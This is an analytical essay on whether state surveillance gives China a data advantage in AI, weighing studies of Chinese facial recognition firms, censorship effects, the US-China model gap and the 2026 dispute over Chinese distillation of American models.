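Many democracies also build, buy and export surveillance tools, so having these tools does not distinguish closed societies from open ones. In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, found AI surveillance systems in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. The count covers only which governments had the tools, not how they used them, and a traffic camera under judicial supervision is very different from the system in Xinjiang.

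More recent cases strengthen the objection. In 2025 American immigration authorities revived a contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel. The same year, an Associated Press investigation found that American technology companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance system. If so, American companies helped create the surveillance that is supposed to distinguish China from open societies.

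Schmeling and Bray's warning about concentrated power applies to open societies too, so surveillance by a democracy is an example of the danger they describe. A society is open if its people can discover such abuses and stop them.

In 2026, several American cities, including Denver, were dropping Flock's license plate cameras. This reply gains some support from those decisions, which suggest that local governments can reverse a decision to buy surveillance equipment. But Schneier (2026), in *July 2026 Archives*, doubted that switching to Axon, another supplier, would make much difference, because its cameras can also collect extensive personal details.

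The cameras also show a weakness in Bray's preference for decentralization. Each city buys its own, but police departments can let others search their records, so the local systems can together form something close to a national tracking network. Dividing ownership among many actors does not distribute power if they share the data they collect. Bray and Jonas's record-matching system would carry the same risk.

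The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes AI as a crucial tool of repression that nevertheless helps activists organize and makes official corruption harder to hide. This supports Bray's case for distributing AI widely, though it also means some of the benefits reach people in closed societies.

The reply works less well for exports. Voters can remove a mayor who buys intrusive cameras, but people abroad cannot vote out the government that let a company sell tools to their police. The reply also changes what "open" means, because if openness depends on whether people can check those in power, a country counts as open only while they can. By the standard in Schmeling and Bray's warning, the United States would have to undergo the review that the Atlantic Council commission proposed for other countries.

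## Does surveillance give China an advantage in AI?

Schmeling and Bray write that "unencumbered societies may have a data advantage" because China can collect information unilaterally, with help from its companies. The algorithms it builds from this information for national security and for understanding human behavior may outpace those of open societies. But in an open society, more people can see the data and how analysts collect and use them, so more people can improve the methods.

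Schmeling and Bray give no evidence for either half of this claim and do not say which half matters more. The answer affects the rest of Bray's argument, because if the data advantage is large, avoiding persistent surveillance will cause open societies to fall behind in AI.

### Facial recognition

The best evidence for a data advantage comes from China's facial recognition industry. Chinese police film the streets from many angles and hire companies to analyze the video, which the companies can also use to train their own software. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether this access helps companies develop products for other customers.

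Beraja's lecture slides, *Data, AI, and the State* (2022), describe the method. The economists identified 7,837 facial recognition companies and searched about three million government contracts, finding 10,677 AI contracts from the police and other public security agencies. To estimate how much data came with a contract, they counted the advanced cameras that the local police had bought. They called contracts from areas with many cameras "data-rich" and those from areas with few "data-scarce". They measured each company's output by the software it registered with the government, sorted by intended customer.

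Any police contract brings money and official connections, so a company might grow after winning one even if the video were useless. The economists therefore compared companies that had all won police contracts:

effect of data = (change in output after a first data-rich contract) − (change in output after a first data-scarce contract)

The researchers also allowed for differences in the companies' age, size and earlier software production. Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about two additional commercial products, equal to 20 percent of the software a company had produced before the contract. This gain outweighed any loss from engineers being moved from commercial projects to police work. A company could reuse the data or algorithms in commercial products, such as a recognition system for shops, and it may also have learned how to handle very large datasets.

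In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether repression itself helps the AI industry grow. They used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and found that police bought more facial recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area. It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because unrest tends to recur in the same places, so the economists looked at the effect of weather. Good weather makes protests more likely, but it had less effect where the police already had more of the technology. Companies that won contracts in areas with more unrest went on to produce more commercial software too.

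So in this industry the Chinese government's demand for control does seem to have funded innovation, as Schmeling and Bray feared. But both studies compare Chinese companies with one another, so they cannot show that China is ahead of any open society. They also count products without measuring their quality. In Beraja's one comparison with the United States, China had AI trade links with 35 autocracies and 49 democracies, while the United States had links with 13 autocracies and 30 democracies. That fits a Chinese advantage, though low prices could produce the same pattern.

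The benefit also comes from government data other than surveillance video. Beraja points out that governments also have a large role in health care, education and basic science. An open society could give companies access to some government records in these areas under strict conditions, which is much closer to the participation Schmeling and Bray recommend than to street surveillance.

### Why language models are different

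Police video helps a facial recognition company because it is almost exactly what the commercial product has to analyze and is hard to get elsewhere. A language model, by contrast, learns mainly from text and computer code, much of which is public, and street video would do little to help it write software. Private messages would be more useful, but the facial recognition studies do not test whether a government could use them to improve language models.

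Some kinds of training also need little data. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University further trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers produced by an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. This was only the final stage of training, as Alibaba's model had already learned from a vast amount of text, but at that stage the quality of the answers matters more than mass collection of data.

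Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo had challenged the idea of a data advantage in a 2019 *Foreign Policy* article, *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies*. They argued that additional data brings diminishing improvements, that researchers were learning to do more with smaller datasets, and that AI advances through openly shared research. Developers of language models went on to use far more data than before, which counts against part of this argument, but they did not need a surveillance state to get it.

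The argument about open research is weaker now, and so is the second half of Schmeling and Bray's claim. An open society benefits from many people examining its methods only if its companies let them. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that American companies have pulled back from sharing their most advanced findings. Most of their best models are closed, while many Chinese companies publish detailed technical reports and release open-weight models, which outsiders can examine and adapt. In *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels calls this contrast a paradox.

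A data advantage might reappear in robotics, because robots need records of physical movement that nobody can copy from the web. Chan reports that local governments in China have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce this data. This is state support rather than surveillance, since the operators record the data as their job. The United States could fund similar laboratories.

### Censorship and false alarms

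A government that controls information may also damage the data it collects. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, argue that censorship and propaganda make a country's data more uniform. A model trained on censored text will tend to leave out the opinions that censors removed. Yang and Roberts add that censored text can affect AI built in democracies, and that data from democracies can improve the AI that authoritarian governments use for repression.

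This weakens the case for a Chinese advantage, but it also means censorship harms Chinese developers less, because they can train on foreign material. Yang and Roberts propose a research agenda and do not estimate the size of either effect. Chinese models have come close to American ones in mathematics and programming, where political censorship removes little that a model needs.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, identify a constraint on using AI for political control, which they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Software that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone must decide how high a score should trigger action. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but if it is high, they miss real opponents.

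The problem is severe because active dissidents are rare. In one of their examples, software that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a threat. (Bray and Jonas's proposal to match records in search of attackers faces the same arithmetic.)

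Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they say that no amount of processing power can change this. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the same software would flag only about 100 innocent people. But such accuracy would be very hard to reach, because people who know what the software looks for change their behavior and local officials distort their figures to please their superiors. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the COVID-19 health codes of bank depositors red to stop them traveling to a protest, which would have misled anyone who later used those codes as health data.

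They accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already know, which is what facial recognition mostly does. This helps reconcile their argument with *AI-tocracy*. Cameras may discourage small local protests by making participants easier to identify, but may still fail to predict or contain a national movement. The data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, two years before protests against the lockdowns broke out across China. The constraint counts against the claim that surveillance lets China understand human behavior better, but does not refute the finding that police video helps companies build products.

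### The gap between American and Chinese models

The best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. Chan had put the gap at "several months or more" in April, and said a shortage of computing power, caused by export controls and smaller budgets, was holding Chinese developers back. Microsoft invested about $80 billion in AI in 2025, while Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion across three years.

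Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, considers the gap between Chinese and American models small. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he said that Chinese models come within 2 or 3 percent of American ones on benchmark tests, at a small fraction of the cost. But when the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, a difference of a few points may hide a larger difference in ability.

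Whatever its exact size, the gap suggests that surveillance data matter less than computing power. For many years China has been far freer than the United States to watch its people, and it is still behind. It might be further behind without those data, but the history of DeepSeek, its best-known AI company, gives little reason to think so. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Graylin says the fund had bought about a thousand processors before Beijing restricted its kind of trading, and that it then hired graduates of leading Chinese universities and found ways to manage with weaker chips. He says the government barely knew about DeepSeek until its models became famous.

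### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means using the outputs of a strong "teacher" model to train a weaker "student". A developer can ask the teacher a difficult question once, save the answer and use it many times in training. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. According to the agencies, these companies had made millions of requests to American models since late 2024,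 and distillation was the core of their development strategy and had saved them time and money.

The Chinese government rejected the accusation the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026). The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026, in the state-run Global Times). In private talks that July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

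An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan takes a similar view, because distillation can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognize many of the Chinese innovations as genuine.

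The view that distillation is one factor among several is more convincing. The agencies infer its importance from the scale of the campaigns, which shows how much the companies wanted the outputs but not how much their models improved. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 first appeared, so it could at most have contributed to later versions.

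The American agencies attribute China's progress to data taken from American models, and the Chinese government attributes it to Chinese engineering. Neither attributes it to surveillance of Chinese citizens, so their dispute hardly matters to whether surveillance gives China a data advantage. If companies with access to a surveillance state's data work so hard to get answers from American chatbots, those answers are probably more useful to them than any data the police could supply.

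This seems to be true even in defense, where Schmeling and Bray expected China to benefit from its data. Chinese military researchers have also trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents described in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

Distillation fits the 2020 essay's warning about the abuse of intellectual work much better. A company that sells access to its model also gives rivals a chance to copy some of what the model can do. The advantage here comes from the openness of the American market. But a developer who mostly copies will struggle to take the lead, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle innovation.

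### Objections to the idea of a race

Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, thinks openness is a disadvantage for a different reason. Gardels (2026) uses "rule" in the title *Why China Will Rule AI* to mean "govern". He argues that no US institution has the authority to control dangerous AI, because power is divided and the public, legislators and companies cannot agree. In his view, the Chinese Communist Party can act quickly and will not let any machine threaten its position.

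Schmeling and Bray conceded that authoritarian governments can act faster, but believed that plurality makes up for it. Gardels challenges that belief. Bray could reply that the Party's control protects the Party, and that an AI system can be loyal to the government and still be unsafe for everyone else. Officials who hide bad news from their superiors may also hide AI accidents. The American government can also act when it chooses to. Graylin says the Commerce Department made Anthropic take a model offline over cybersecurity fears, days after President Trump had issued a supposedly voluntary policy.

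This reply is harder for Bray to make than for some other defenders of open societies because he opposes restricting AI and wants people to run powerful models on their own devices. That would leave any government with less to control, so he has to show that local detection of misuse can achieve what Gardels expects from a central authority.

Graylin doesn't think the United States and China are in an AI race, because their goals differ. He thinks many Americans want to be first to build artificial general intelligence, while China mainly wants useful AI throughout its economy. His best evidence is that Beijing restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which he estimates are about twice as good as Huawei's. A government desperate to build artificial general intelligence first would have bought them.

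Bray can accept much of this, because the 2020 strategy sets no end point for the competition and aims for mutual dependence in trade. When he testified in 2025, his example of Chinese competition was the AI Plus program. Graylin cites the same program to show that China is not in the race Americans imagine. The two positions are compatible, because countries can compete over who uses AI best without racing to build the most powerful system.

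Graylin's account of Chinese regulation challenges the word "unencumbered" more directly. He says China regulates AI more heavily than Europe does. Developers must follow rules on where their data come from, label AI-generated material and have models certified before release, and they are liable for harm their models cause. Bray could answer that these rules bind companies, while the Party remains free to watch whomever it likes. The distinction is fair, but companies build the models, and the state's data help them only when the state shares them, as the police did with facial recognition companies.

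In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan makes the related argument that Chinese companies are competing to make models efficient, get people around the world to adopt them, and build AI into cars, phones and robots. American companies lead in overall performance, but developers have downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. China also has an advantage in robots because it can manufacture them cheaply.

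This challenges the idea that a single asset, such as data, could decide the contest. Surveillance video might help with cameras and perhaps with self-driving cars, but cheap manufacturing and free models explain more of the successes Chan describes. Bray prefers open-weight models, so he has a good reply on adoption: he can urge American companies to release more of their own. People can also run a Chinese model on their own computers, where Beijing cannot see how they use it, though any gaps censorship left in its training remain.

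Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the US military, pressed for more defense spending on AI to counter China and won lucrative contracts. Their financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence when someone says that China's data will put it ahead, though the threat may still be real. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how the two powers build and govern AI. Bray could answer this objection by proposing that countries outside both camps have a say in the rules, which would also help the United States recruit the allies his strategy needs.
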